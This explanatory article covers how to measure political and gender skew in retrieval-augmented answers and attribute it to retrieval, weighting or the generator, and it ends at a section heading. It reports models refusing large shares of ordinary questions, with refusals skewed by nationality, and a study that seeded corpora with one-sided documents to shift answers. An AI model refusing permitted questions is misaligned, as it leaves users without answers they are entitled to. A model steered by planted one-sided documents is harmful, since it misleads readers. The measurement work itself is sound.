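# Locating where bias enters in retrieval-augmented answers

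## What a retrieval-augmented answer is and how a skew in it is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode work this way. According to Google, they retrieve pages from its search index, review the information in them and link to pages that support the response. Developers turned to RAG because a language model's knowledge stops when its training ends. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) give examples of information a model lacks, such as a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news.

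A RAG answer can favour one side of a dispute even if every sentence in it is accurate. Across many questions, a system can also name men far more often than women when either would be a suitable answer. A skew is a systematic lean of this kind, measured against a stated reference point. It can enter at several steps between the question and the answer, and the finished text often looks the same regardless of which step introduced it.

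### From question to cited answer

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) built a set of politically contested questions to test RAG systems. They paired one question, "How does changing the minimum wage impact workers and businesses?", with two possible answers. One is that a higher minimum wage improves living standards for low-income workers, and the other is that it eliminates jobs and hurts small businesses. Both could be true at once, so a system can lean heavily towards either without stating a falsehood.

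Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders convert web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text, cut the text into passages and store the passages in a searchable index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as the first of seven steps. Tang and colleagues point out that cutting text into passages of fixed length can split it in the middle of a thought. For example, a study's finding on pay may land in one passage and its warning about reduced hours in the next.

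The system may search for a question as written or turn it into several queries, a practice Google calls query fan-out. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, Google's model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The minimum wage question could fan out into "minimum wage and poverty" and "minimum wage and small business closures", and dropping either query would change what the system retrieves.

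The retriever then fetches candidate documents. Some retrievers match words. Others, called embedders, turn the query and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning) and fetch the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. A reranker usually then scores each document together with the query, which is more precise than comparing vectors, according to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026). The reranker also picks the subset of candidates that will serve as evidence, according to *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026). For example, it might receive fifty passages on the minimum wage and keep five.

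The system removes duplicates from those five passages and places them in the prompt as the context. The generator, a language model, reads the question and the context and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. The answer may also draw on the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. In a search agent, the same components retrieve passages and write the answer, but the model decides what to look for and when to stop.

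### Three stages at which a skew can enter

Suppose the system replies that raising the minimum wage lifts the incomes of low-paid workers, cites two studies, and doesn't mention jobs or small firms. This answer could have come about in at least three ways.

In one of them the fault lies in selection, the stage that determines which documents reach the model. All five passages concerned incomes, and the generator summarized them faithfully. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added truthful but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions, until the additions made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic. The answers of all four generators they tested moved towards the side of the added documents, and moved further as the share rose. Common RAG metrics can miss this shift because they compare the answer with its context and with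 the question, so an answer that accurately restates a one-sided context still scores well.

The same reply could come from a balanced context. Suppose three passages covered incomes and two covered employment, but the employment passages barely affected what the model wrote, perhaps because they were in the middle of the prompt or conflicted with what it had learned in training. This is a fault in weighting, which is how much each document influences the answer.

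Alternatively, the model may have drawn on all five passages but introduced the skew during synthesis, the stage at which it words the answer. For example, the draft might report income gains as established but job losses as something "critics fear", or it might leave the job losses out of its closing summary. Weighting and synthesis are hard to tell apart from outside the model because it does both in a single pass.

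Reading a skewed answer more closely will not show where the bias entered. Tang and colleagues note that a bad decision made before retrieval, such as how to rewrite a query, shows up only as a weaker answer, with no trace of where the loss occurred. Diagnosis therefore starts with a measure of skew that means the same thing at every point in the system.

### The signed skew score

Kim and colleagues use a simple one. For each answer they ask two yes-or-no questions: does it represent side 1, and does it represent side 2? Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. They subtract the second number from the first and average the results over all questions:

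skew = (number of answers representing side 1 − number representing side 2) ÷ number of answers

The score runs from −1, when every answer represents only side 2, to 1, when every answer represents only side 1. An answer that represents both sides counts in both totals, so its contributions cancel. Either side can be labeled side 1. In their political test, Kim and colleagues made conservative views side 1 and liberal views side 2, so a negative score means a liberal lean.

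Suppose ten contested questions on economic policy, including the minimum wage, each get one answer. Two answers give only the conservative case (side 1), seven give only the liberal case (side 2), and one gives both. The answer that gives both counts once for each side, so the totals are 3 for side 1 and 8 for side 2, and the skew is (3 − 8) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

The same arithmetic works on documents as well as answers, which makes the score useful for diagnosis. The answer skew, R, is the score for the final answers. The retrieval skew, E, is the score for the retrieved documents. The model-alone skew, L, is the score for answers that the generator writes without documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Kim and colleagues measured −0.50 on the answers, −0.43 on the top retrieved document and −0.85 on the model alone. All three skews have the same sign, and the answer skew lies between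 the other two.

When the system retrieves several documents per question, a measure of skew has to combine their leans into one score. A plain average gives the fifth document as much weight as the first. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of Twitter search on which Kim and colleagues drew, gave more weight to the top of the list. It computed the average lean of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, and then averaged those averages. With five results, the top one carries about 46% of the total weight and the last one 4%. This weighting suits human readers, who look mostly at the first few results. A language model may spread its attention differently, so the weights for a RAG system need to be measured separately.

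A set of answers can score near zero even if every answer is one-sided. Five answers that give only the conservative case and five that give only the liberal case average to zero, as do ten answers that each give both. Yang and colleagues therefore use their version of the score to describe a whole set of answers, and they see no problem in a single answer that takes a side. A study concerned with what individual users read should also report the share of one-sided answers. Refusals need a separate count because a system that declines every question also scores zero.

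### Choosing a reference point

A skew of −0.5 is measured from zero, which stands for equal shares. Whether equal shares are the right standard depends on the questions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that some form of position-taking on any political topic cannot be avoided, even by inaction, and that developers can only approximate neutrality. If so, the evaluator picks the standard, and it is sensible to pick it before measuring and publish it with the score.

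Equal shares are a good target when the questions are written for that target. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, paired each question with two answers designed to be equally plausible, one from each group. If a system keeps choosing the same group, its preference therefore does not come from the questions. The researchers add that the equal-share target follows from this design and is "not a general requirement" for arbitrary questions.

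A different standard is the balance of a candidate pool, a fixed set of documents that the system could have read for the question. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each document an evidence score between −1 and 1 and use the average as the target. If a pool of 40 documents on the minimum wage contains 12 for side 1, 24 for side 2 and 4 that cover both, its balance is (12 − 24) ÷ 40 = −0.3. A context that also averages −0.3 represents the pool fairly, although it leans toward side 2. A context of five side 2 documents scores −1 and misses the target by 0.7.

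Kulshrestha and colleagues had used the same comparison on Twitter. They compared the lean of the ranked results with the lean a user would have seen if shown relevant tweets at random. For 25 political queries in December 2015, the relevant tweets already leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking shifted that lean and in some cases reversed it. Without this baseline, they would have attributed the lean already in the relevant tweets to the ranking.

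The pool can itself be lopsided. Ten reprints of one press release count as ten documents unless the evaluator removes the copies or gives them less weight. Xiao and colleagues allow both adjustments. They present the target as a description of one specified pool, not as an estimate of the whole web or of the truth.

Only the weight of good evidence bears on whether an answer is true, and it can contradict the standard of equal shares. Suppose a system answers ten questions about whether human activity is warming the climate, and affirms the scientific consensus every time. With the consensus as side 1, the score is 1, the largest skew the scale allows, yet the answers are sound by the weight of evidence. To score zero, the system would have to give the rejection of climate science as much room as the science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) calls this false balance, the presentation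 of an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. The paper tested whether models fall into false balance when a user expresses doubt about climate change, and reports that they do not.

Moral questions can call for a consistent stance too. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests how models write about 212 political issues, including 25 that concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Most people would want a model to be consistently negative about those 25.

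There is no such shortcut for the minimum wage. To apply the evidence standard, a reviewer would have to read the studies on pay and employment, judge their quality and decide how far they favour each side, and another reviewer might reach a different conclusion. This extra work and possible disagreement are a good reason to use the pool as the reference when testing document selection, and to keep the weight of evidence for questions where experts have already reviewed the studies. Whichever reference is used, the evaluator subtracts its value from the answer's score. An answer skew of −0.5 is therefore 0.5 away from equal shares but only 0.2 away from a pool whose balance is −0.3.

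### Attributing a skew to a stage

Attributing a skew to a stage is a causal claim that the answers would have leaned less if that stage had worked differently and everything else had stayed the same. The direct test is to change one stage, hold the others fixed, run the same questions again and measure how much the answer skew changes.

With the ten economic questions, an evaluator could keep the generator, the prompt and the wording of the questions, and replace the retrieved documents with a set split evenly between the sides. If the answer skew goes from −0.5 to −0.3, the choice of documents accounted for 0.2 of the skew under those conditions. The remaining 0.3 appears even with balanced documents, so the evaluator would next look for its source in weighting and synthesis. Kim and colleagues varied the retrieved documents on a larger scale. They retrained an embedder to many different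 degrees of lean and connected 40 versions of it to six generators. With the resulting 240 systems, they could vary the retrieval skew while keeping the generator and the collection fixed.

The test is less reliable if the replacement documents differ from the originals in more than the side they support. A hand-balanced set may be shorter, older or less relevant than the original set, and any of those differences could change the answers. Kim and colleagues include a noise term in their model of the system for this reason. The best replacements match the originals in length, date and relevance.

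The effects of changes tested separately may not add up to the effect of making them together. For example, a change in the documents may strongly affect a generator that follows its context closely but barely affect one that relies on what it learned in training. Xiao and colleagues designed their experiment to detect such dependence. They varied how a search process picked documents and when it stopped, and ran all four combinations on the same questions, for 4,800 runs in total. The four results show the effect of each change alone and how far their combined effect differs from the sum. If an evaluator tests one stage at a time and the effects do not sum to the total, the stages probably interact, and the evaluator should test the changes together before attributing the skew to one stage.

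If the balance of the selected documents differs from that of the pool, the selection was unrepresentative. This does not show that the selection changed the generator's answers. Testing that requires a second run with a representative set.

### Errors in labels, samples and wording

Every score above depends on the answers being labelled correctly, usually by another language model, known as a judge. If nobody checks the judge's labels, its errors can produce a skew that isn't in the answers. For example, if 100 answers are split evenly between the two sides, the true score is zero. A judge that recognizes 90% of the side 2 answers but mistakes 30% of the side 1 answers for side 2 will label 45 + 15 = 60 answers as side 2 and 40 as side 1, which gives a skew of −0.2.

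To correct for the judge's errors, an evaluator has people label a sample of the same answers and uses those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. In the example, the evaluator subtracts the false-alarm rate (0.30) from the reported share for side 2 (0.60) and divides the result by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.90 − 0.30), which gives the true share of 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong, with a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the test set and the human-labelled sample. The same formula applies to any label with two values.

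The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors. It can also fail when an evaluator reuses one human-labelled sample for two different generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions this way. One judge's divisor was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, so a correction learned on the first did not fit the second. With a shared sample, the estimated difference between the models was confidently negative when the true difference was positive. Anyone comparing two generators, or one system before and after a fix, therefore needs human labels for both.

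Human annotators also disagree with each other. When Kim and colleagues had three annotators sort 100 political documents into left, centre and right, pairs of annotators agreed on 64.0% of the documents on average. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the humans 60.0% of the time. They reasonably take this as a sign that the judge is about as good as a person, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements lean one way, which matters most for a skew score. Röttger and colleagues got much more consistent labels by asking for the stance on one named issue. Two annotators disagreed on 14 of 500 responses, and the classifier model almost never confused "pro" and "con" texts. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests asking a judge whether an answer supports a particular claim, such as one about the minimum wage, rather than whether it sounds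 left-wing. As a further precaution, Yang and colleagues used a judge from a different model family than the generator.

A score from too few questions could be due to chance. The ten answers above gave −0.5, but the 95% interval runs from close to −1 to about 0. With 210 questions and the same mix of answers, it would run from roughly −0.61 to −0.39. Such intervals are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one, then computes the score, and repeats this many times. Xiao and colleagues draw whole questions and keep all the runs of a question together, because twenty runs of the minimum wage question are still evidence about only one question.

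Using a single wording per question is the easiest of these errors to overlook. On Twitter, Kulshrestha and colleagues found that differently phrased queries about the same debate could return results with significantly different leans. In a RAG system, the wording affects both the retriever and the generator. "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" will retrieve different documents than a neutral version and may also change the tone of the model's answer. Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 request templates from real conversations, removed the loaded phrases and combined each template with every issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, which produced 2.49 million prompts. An audit of one system can use far fewer. A handful of neutral paraphrases per question, averaged before scoring and kept together in the bootstrap, will show whether the lean comes from the topic or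 from one way of asking about it.

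## Dividing the skew between retrieval and the model

An evaluator can measure how much of a skew comes from retrieval by repeating the document swap with sets that lean to different degrees, keeping the generator fixed and recording the answer skew each time. Retrieval can account for much of the skew if the answer skew changes closely with the documents' lean. If it hardly changes, the evaluator has to look at the generator.

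The results can be plotted with the retrieval skew, E, on the horizontal axis and the answer skew, R, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line through the points is the sensitivity, s, which is the change in R per unit change in E. If s is 0.5, replacing an evenly split set of documents (E = 0) with a set that all favours side 1 (E = 1) raises R by 0.5. The height of the line at E = 0 is the answer skew that remains when the documents are balanced.

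### Fitting a line with one document per question

Kim and colleagues write the relationship as

R = s·E + L + ε

L is the model-alone skew, and ε is the noise term, which covers everything the documents change apart from their lean.

The embedder they retrained to vary E has 109 million parameters. The original favoured documents about men and documents with liberal views, so they trained it towards women and conservative views. They made 60 versions for each topic by varying how much of the embedder they retrained, how long they trained it, and how far they blended the result with the original, then kept 20 per topic that covered the range evenly. The six generators were three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Each system retrieved one document per question. The test had 145 questions that could be answered with either a man's or a woman's name, and 200 political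 questions with a liberal and a conservative option.

Each generator's points fell roughly on a straight line, but the slopes differed. On gender, all six generators followed the documents closely. When asked who led a movement for civil rights, Llama 405B answered "Martin Luther King Jr." when the original embedder retrieved a text about him, and "Rosa Parks" when a retrained embedder retrieved one about her. The generators differed more on politics. Given a question about the government's role in the move to renewable energy and the same Republican text in favour of free markets, Llama 8B chose the conservative option and Gemma 9B chose the liberal one.

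Kim and colleagues also give the retrieval skew at which each generator's answers balance out. The result for the original embedder, whose E was −0.43 on the political questions, provides a second point for each generator. The last two columns below come from the line estimated from these two points, so they are approximate.

| Generator (politics) | Model alone, L | Answers at E = −0.43 | E at which R = 0 | Approximate s | Line at E = 0 |
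|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the same embedder, Llama 8B and Llama 405B produce almost the same answer skew, −0.50 and −0.47. The documents account for nearly all of the 405B model's skew (1.00 × −0.43 = −0.43). They account for only about half of the 8B model's (0.60 × −0.43 = −0.26), and the other −0.24 would remain even if the documents were balanced.

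This division measures skew from equal shares. If the candidate pool leans by −0.3, the retriever accounts only for the difference between −0.43 and −0.3. For Llama 8B, the retriever's contribution is then 0.60 × −0.13, or about −0.08.

A generator's own lean poorly predicts its sensitivity to retrieved documents. Mistral leans strongly without documents but follows them more than Gemma 9B, which hardly leans at all. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how models' political stances shift with a user's terminology, premises and stated ideology, and likewise recommended that evaluators measure both where a stance starts and how far it moves.

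The reason gender questions produce steeper lines is unclear. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations but not to balance the names of public figures. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, since a model can copy a name from a biography but has to match a political text to one of two options. Kim and colleagues attribute the largest Llama's higher sensitivity to its better use of context, which fits the three Llama models but has not been tested more widely. All six generators date from 2024, so anyone evaluating a current system should measure its sensitivity directly.

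The method of varying E also affects the result. Kim and colleagues tried picking at random among the top three or top eight documents, but E barely changed because nearly all of those documents leaned the same way. They also shifted each query's vector towards the word "female" or "republican", which changed E but made retrieval worse. On a standard measure of the top document's relevance, the original embedder scored 0.526, the retrained embedders that balanced the answers scored 0.481 to 0.528, and the shifted queries scored 0.369 to 0.506. Some slopes also changed, which Kim and colleagues attributed to the poorer retrieval. An evaluator should report relevance alongside E for every setting, so that readers can see whether the documents became less relevant as their lean changed.

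The relationship was also linear for a second embedder and for other document collections, but not in a test that varied the balance of the collection while using a very heavily retrained embedder. It is safer to fit the line using settings close to those of the deployed system.

### Giving each position its own weight

Most RAG systems put several documents in the context. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula by giving each position a separate weight:

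R = w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + … + wₖ·Eₖ + L + ε

Here E₁ is the average lean of the documents in first position across all questions, E₂ is the same for second position, and k is the number of documents. Suppose two positions have weights 0.4 and 0.2, and the answers lean by −0.2 when both positions are balanced. If the first documents average −0.5 and the second 0.5, the answer skew is −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3. Swapping the two positions gives −0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1. A single figure for E, averaged over the whole context, would be zero in both cases and so would not show this difference.

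Zhao and colleagues controlled the lean at each position directly instead of retraining an embedder. They split the collection by side, retrieved candidates from each half, and picked a side at random for each position with a chosen probability. An 80% chance of side 1, for example, gives an expected lean of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They tested 36 combinations of leans with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five, on four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With two topics, that makes 24 settings of generator, topic and number of documents.

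To check the formula, they fitted it to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every combination once. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On politics, R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987, with an average error between 0.03 and 0.08 on the skew scale. On gender with two documents, R² was at least 0.987 for all four generators. With five documents, it stayed high for Llama but fell to 0.398 for Gemma, which refused many of the gender questions.

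These predictions are for an average over 200 or more questions, and the fitting and testing used the same questions. A high R² does not show which document changed a particular answer. When Zhao and colleagues applied the weights from one set of political questions to another, the general pattern across positions held but the values changed.

They also tested the formula in a harder way, by using it to pick documents that should bring the answer skew within 0.1 of zero and then running the system with those documents. They report successful predictions in 17 of the 24 settings, which matches the number in which the observed skew landed within 0.1. Three of the seven misses were Gemma's political answers, at −0.13 to −0.16. Those are close to the limit, and errors of that size are compatible with a high R². The largest miss was Gemma on gender with five documents, at −0.25.

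In the gender tests with five documents, some positions had negative weights. Taken literally, a negative weight means that putting more biographies of women in that position led to fewer women in the answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may be the reason. In the formula, a document has the same effect whatever else is in the context. If a fourth biography mainly changes how the model uses the first, the regression has no term for that interaction, which may then appear as a negative weight. A small negative weight could also be due to chance, so it needs a confidence interval before it is interpreted. Tests that reorder the same documents can then show whether the position itself is responsible.

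### Why one comparison with and without retrieval is not enough

Running the system once with retrieval and once without takes less time than running 36 combinations. This comparison shows whether adding a particular collection helps, but not how much of the skew comes from the documents and how much from the model. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) makes the comparison with two document collections. On BOLD, a set of prompts for open-ended writing, the bias score was 6.32 without retrieval, 5.31 with one collection and 4.78 with the other.

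The baseline results of Zhao and colleagues show what goes wrong. On the political questions, Llama scored −0.72 alone, the top retrieved documents scored −0.12, and the combined system scored −0.30. With ε set to zero, the formula of Kim and colleagues gives

s = (R − L) ÷ E = (−0.30 + 0.72) ÷ −0.12 = −3.5

This result makes no sense, because it would mean that moving the documents one unit towards the conservative side moves the answers 3.5 units towards the liberal side, on a scale only 2 units long. On gender, the same model scored −0.073 alone, and the documents and the system both scored −0.8. That gives (−0.8 + 0.073) ÷ −0.8, or about 0.91, which looks reasonable. The table shows the same calculation for all four generators with one retrieved document.

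| Topic and generator | Model alone, L | Documents, E | Answers, R | Refused when alone | s from one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama | −0.72 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0% | −3.5 |
| Politics, Qwen | −0.80 | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0% | −4.0 |
| Politics, Mistral | −0.225 | −0.12 | −0.32 | 65.5% | 0.79 |
| Politics, Gemma | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.165 | 89% | 0.54 |
| Gender, Llama | −0.073 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0% | 0.91 |
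| Gender, Qwen | −0.255 | −0.8 | −0.791 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0 | −0.8 | −0.782 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Gender, Gemma | −0.032 | −0.8 | −0.673 | 96.8% | 0.80 |

A single comparison gives one equation with two unknowns, s and ε. Setting ε to zero attributes every effect of adding documents to s. The resulting error is larger when E is close to zero, because the calculation divides by E. An ε of 0.1 changes the estimate of s by 0.83 when E is −0.12, but by only 0.125 when E is −0.8.

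There are good reasons to expect a large ε. Even a neutral document gives the model something to work from besides its own lean. The instructions may also change when a document is added. In the political test of Kim and colleagues, the prompt without a document asked for the best answer, while the prompt with one asked for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT", so the model-alone skew was measured on a slightly different task.

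This effect was large for Llama 405B. The slope was 1.00, the documents' skew was −0.43 and the model's skew without documents was −0.81, so the formula without ε predicts −1.24, which is below the bottom of the scale. The system scored −0.47, so ε was about 0.77. An error that large, with the same sign for all three Llama models, is a systematic effect of adding documents.

Another possible formula has the documents replace part of the model's lean instead of adding to it: R = w·E + (1 − w)·L. For Zhao and colleagues' Llama on politics, this gives a sensible w of 0.70. It also comes close to the political lines in the first table. With balanced documents, it predicts a skew of −0.34 for Llama 8B, against −0.24 on the line, and 0 for Llama 405B, against −0.04. But it fails on Kim and colleagues' gender questions, where Llama 8B has a slope of about 1. The formula therefore predicts almost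 no skew with balanced documents, while the line gives about −0.37.

A single comparison can also give a plausible but wrong value of s. For Llama 8B on those gender questions, comparing the model with and without retrieval gives s = 0.40, less than half the slope of the line.

The evaluator therefore needs to measure the skew with balanced documents directly. A minimal design has three retrieval settings with otherwise similar documents, two that lean in opposite directions and one that is balanced. Two settings are enough to fit a line, and the third tests whether the relationship is linear. If each of five positions has its own weight, there are six numbers to estimate, which requires at least six settings, and more to test the fit. The run without documents is still useful for measuring the lean the model learned in training.

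The reverse experiment holds the documents constant and studies the generator. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), for instance, gives each model one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article, and traces the facts in the answer back to those articles.

### Refusals that look like neutrality

Some of the most plausible sensitivities in the table above come from the least informative runs. Gemma on its own refused 96.8% of the 220 gender questions. Its score of −0.032 comes from seven answers, all naming men. Refusals count in the total, so the score stays near zero however lopsided those few answers are.

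Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues published the raw counts from a similar run in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Without retrieval, Gemma chose a man 8 times and a woman once, and gave no valid answer to 211 questions. With one retrieved document, it chose a man 169 times and a woman 19 times, and gave no valid answer to 32 questions. Among the questions Gemma did answer, the skew was −0.78 without the document and −0.80 with it. Because the overall score also counts questions without a valid answer, it went from −0.032 to −0.682, which makes it look as if retrieval created the skew.

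Nine answers are too few to conclude that retrieval changed nothing. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.04 to −0.99, and the nine questions Gemma answered may be unusual. The model-alone skew is therefore unknown in this case. "Refusal" here covers any output other than one of the two options, and many of Gemma's outputs were empty. Some of the counted refusals may have been failures to follow the format.

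In Zhao and colleagues' baseline results on politics, adding one document appears to make both Gemma and Mistral more liberal, moving Gemma's score from −0.10 to −0.165 and Mistral's from −0.225 to −0.32. Counting only the answered questions, by dividing each score by the share answered, reverses the direction. Gemma then goes from −0.91 to −0.20 and Mistral from −0.65 to −0.32, so on this measure retrieval made both models less liberal.

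Adding documents can also make a model look less skewed because it refuses more often. When Gemma was given five documents instead of one, its refusals rose from 14.5% to 53.6% and its overall gender skew shrank from −0.673 to −0.418. Among the questions it answered, the skew grew from −0.79 to −0.90.

The scoring method can also hide a model's reluctance to answer. In their political test, Kim and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B, a method that cannot record a refusal. They describe the Gemma models as close to the political centre. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma 9B refused 89% of the political questions, and 21 of its 22 answers were liberal. The two studies used different questions, but a near-zero score for Gemma may partly reflect reluctance to choose.

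When only answered questions are counted, each retrieval setting may be scored on different questions. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which measured how the political neutrality of 11 models changes with the language of the prompt, handled this problem by repeating its analysis with two filters. One dropped only the results affected by a model's own refusals. The stricter one dropped a topic in a given language for every model if any model had refused it. In a RAG test, the strict filter would remove a question from all retrieval settings if the system refused it in any of them. It would leave at most seven questions in Gemma's gender results, which shows that the run without documents is unusable.

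Refusals can also be skewed. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Kashif and colleagues then scored the refusals with seven common bias measures, including four that use a language model as the judge. None identified the difference in refusals. With one judge, including the refusals lowered the measured gap between the nationalities from a ratio of 2.38 to 2.03, because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased. A judge that sees one response at a time cannot detect that a model refuses one group more often.

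They propose to remedy this by reporting each group's refusal rate next to the skew among completed answers. They also suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In a second set of prompts, the search for refusal phrases such as "I can't" at first missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Correcting this raised the ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about Americans from 1.15 to 1.76.

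Newer models still refuse political questions often enough to affect a score. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on matched pairs of prompts about international conflicts, and full refusals ranged from 0% for Mistral-Small-3.2 to 22.2% for Qwen3.5-122B.

### Exposure, utility and attribution

Fitting a line to E and R treats the generator as a single unit. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) divide the process differently and study a different kind of unfairness, in which a system answers questions about some groups less accurately than others. Their example is a request for an article on population trends in rural counties of the Great Plains. Most demographic studies cover larger places, so the retriever may find few documents on rural counties, or the generator may rely more on the documents about cities.

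They measure three things for each group of documents:

- Exposure is how many of the retrieved documents belong to the group.
- Utility is how much the answer improves when the model reads one of these documents on its own, compared with reading none. A document that makes the answer worse counts as zero.
- Attribution is how many of the group's documents support the final answer, according to a separate model that checks whether one text implies another.

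Exposure describes which documents the retriever selects, and attribution is meant to capture how much weight the generator gives them. Utility depends on both, because the generator can benefit from a document only if the retriever finds it.

Dehghan and McDonald combined three retrievers with two generators and tested them on Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history. The system had to write an article from its title or a title from its article, with ten other documents as context. The researchers sorted the articles in four ways, such as by popularity, into four groups each time. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the original.

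Retrieval improved average accuracy but usually widened the gaps between groups. When one generator wrote geography articles, the gap between the most and least accurate popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with a keyword retriever. There were exceptions, such as a test of writing titles for military history articles, in which retrieval cut a gap from 10.8 points to 1.6.

The three measures did not explain these gaps consistently. In some tests, groups with more exposure, utility and attribution also had more accurate answers. In others, the relationship was negative. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups with poor answers before retrieval have more room to improve, even if the system retrieves few useful documents about them. This is plausible but hard to test with correlations alone, because it allows for either a positive or a negative relationship.

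The correlations also rest on very little data, since each compares rankings of just four groups. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect positive or negative correlation would arise by chance one time in twelve. No single correlation can therefore meet the usual 5% standard. Averaging the results over three retrievers helps less than it seems to, because all three were tested with the same questions and generator.

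The definitions also have gaps. Exposure counts the first and tenth documents equally, although the weights found by Zhao and colleagues differ by position. Utility tests each document alone, so it misses cases where two documents help only together. The attribution check finds agreement between a document and the answer, which can occur even if the model could have stated the fact without the document. The three measures cover a group's documents across all questions, while accuracy covers only the questions about that group.

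The measures are still useful for choosing what to test. If a group has low exposure, an evaluator can add relevant documents about it, rerun the same questions and see whether accuracy improves. If exposure is adequate but attribution is low, adding documents is less likely to help, and the evaluator can instead look at how the generator uses the ones it has.

### When the stages interact

Even well-designed swaps may not yield a single division of the skew, and the political results of Kim and colleagues include a clear example. The table below shows the answer skew for two generators, each with the original embedder and with a retrained one. The figure for Gemma with the retrained embedder is an estimate from Gemma's line.

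| | Llama 405B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedder (E = −0.43) | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| Retrained embedder (E = 0.04) | 0.00 | about 0.02 |

Llama 405B with the original embedder has a skew of −0.47. Replacing the embedder removes all of the skew, while replacing the generator removes 0.45 of it. Added together, the two stages appear to account for 0.92 of a skew of 0.47. This happens because the skew requires both a liberal set of documents and a generator that follows them, so removing either one is enough.

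If an evaluator swaps the embedder and the generator one at a time, whichever is swapped first appears to account for almost all of the skew. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives a single answer by convention, but that answer doesn't show that either repair would work alone.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculated separately, the exposures account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cases, which add up to 54.2%, but together they account for about 44%. Separate shares can add up to more than 100%.

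Offsetting leans are harder to notice because the answers look balanced. With political documents at E = 0.40, Llama 8B's answers have zero skew because the documents contribute about 0.24 and the generator about −0.24. A total of zero can't be divided into percentages, even though both stages lean. If someone replaced the retriever with a balanced one, the answers would have a skew of about −0.24, and the new retriever would seem to have caused it. The same risk applies to any system whose developers tuned the embedder or the ranking to cancel the generator's lean.

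One way to deal with interaction is to report it separately. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for medical research, splits a treatment's effect into four parts: one direct, one through an intermediate step, and two from the combination of the treatment with that step. Similarly, a loaded question such as "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" affects the retriever and the generator separately, and it can also make the generator give more weight to documents that share the question's premise.

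Unlike most medical researchers, someone testing a RAG system can usually set both factors, the question's wording and the retrieved documents, independently. They can pair the loaded question with the documents retrieved for a neutral version, and the neutral question with the documents retrieved for the loaded one. With the two original pairings, this gives four answer skews. If the loaded wording shifts the answers by 0.1 with the neutral documents and by 0.3 with the documents it retrieves, the difference of 0.2 is the interaction. It comes from the combination of wording and documents, so assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

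## Tracing skewed documents to the collection, the query or the ranking

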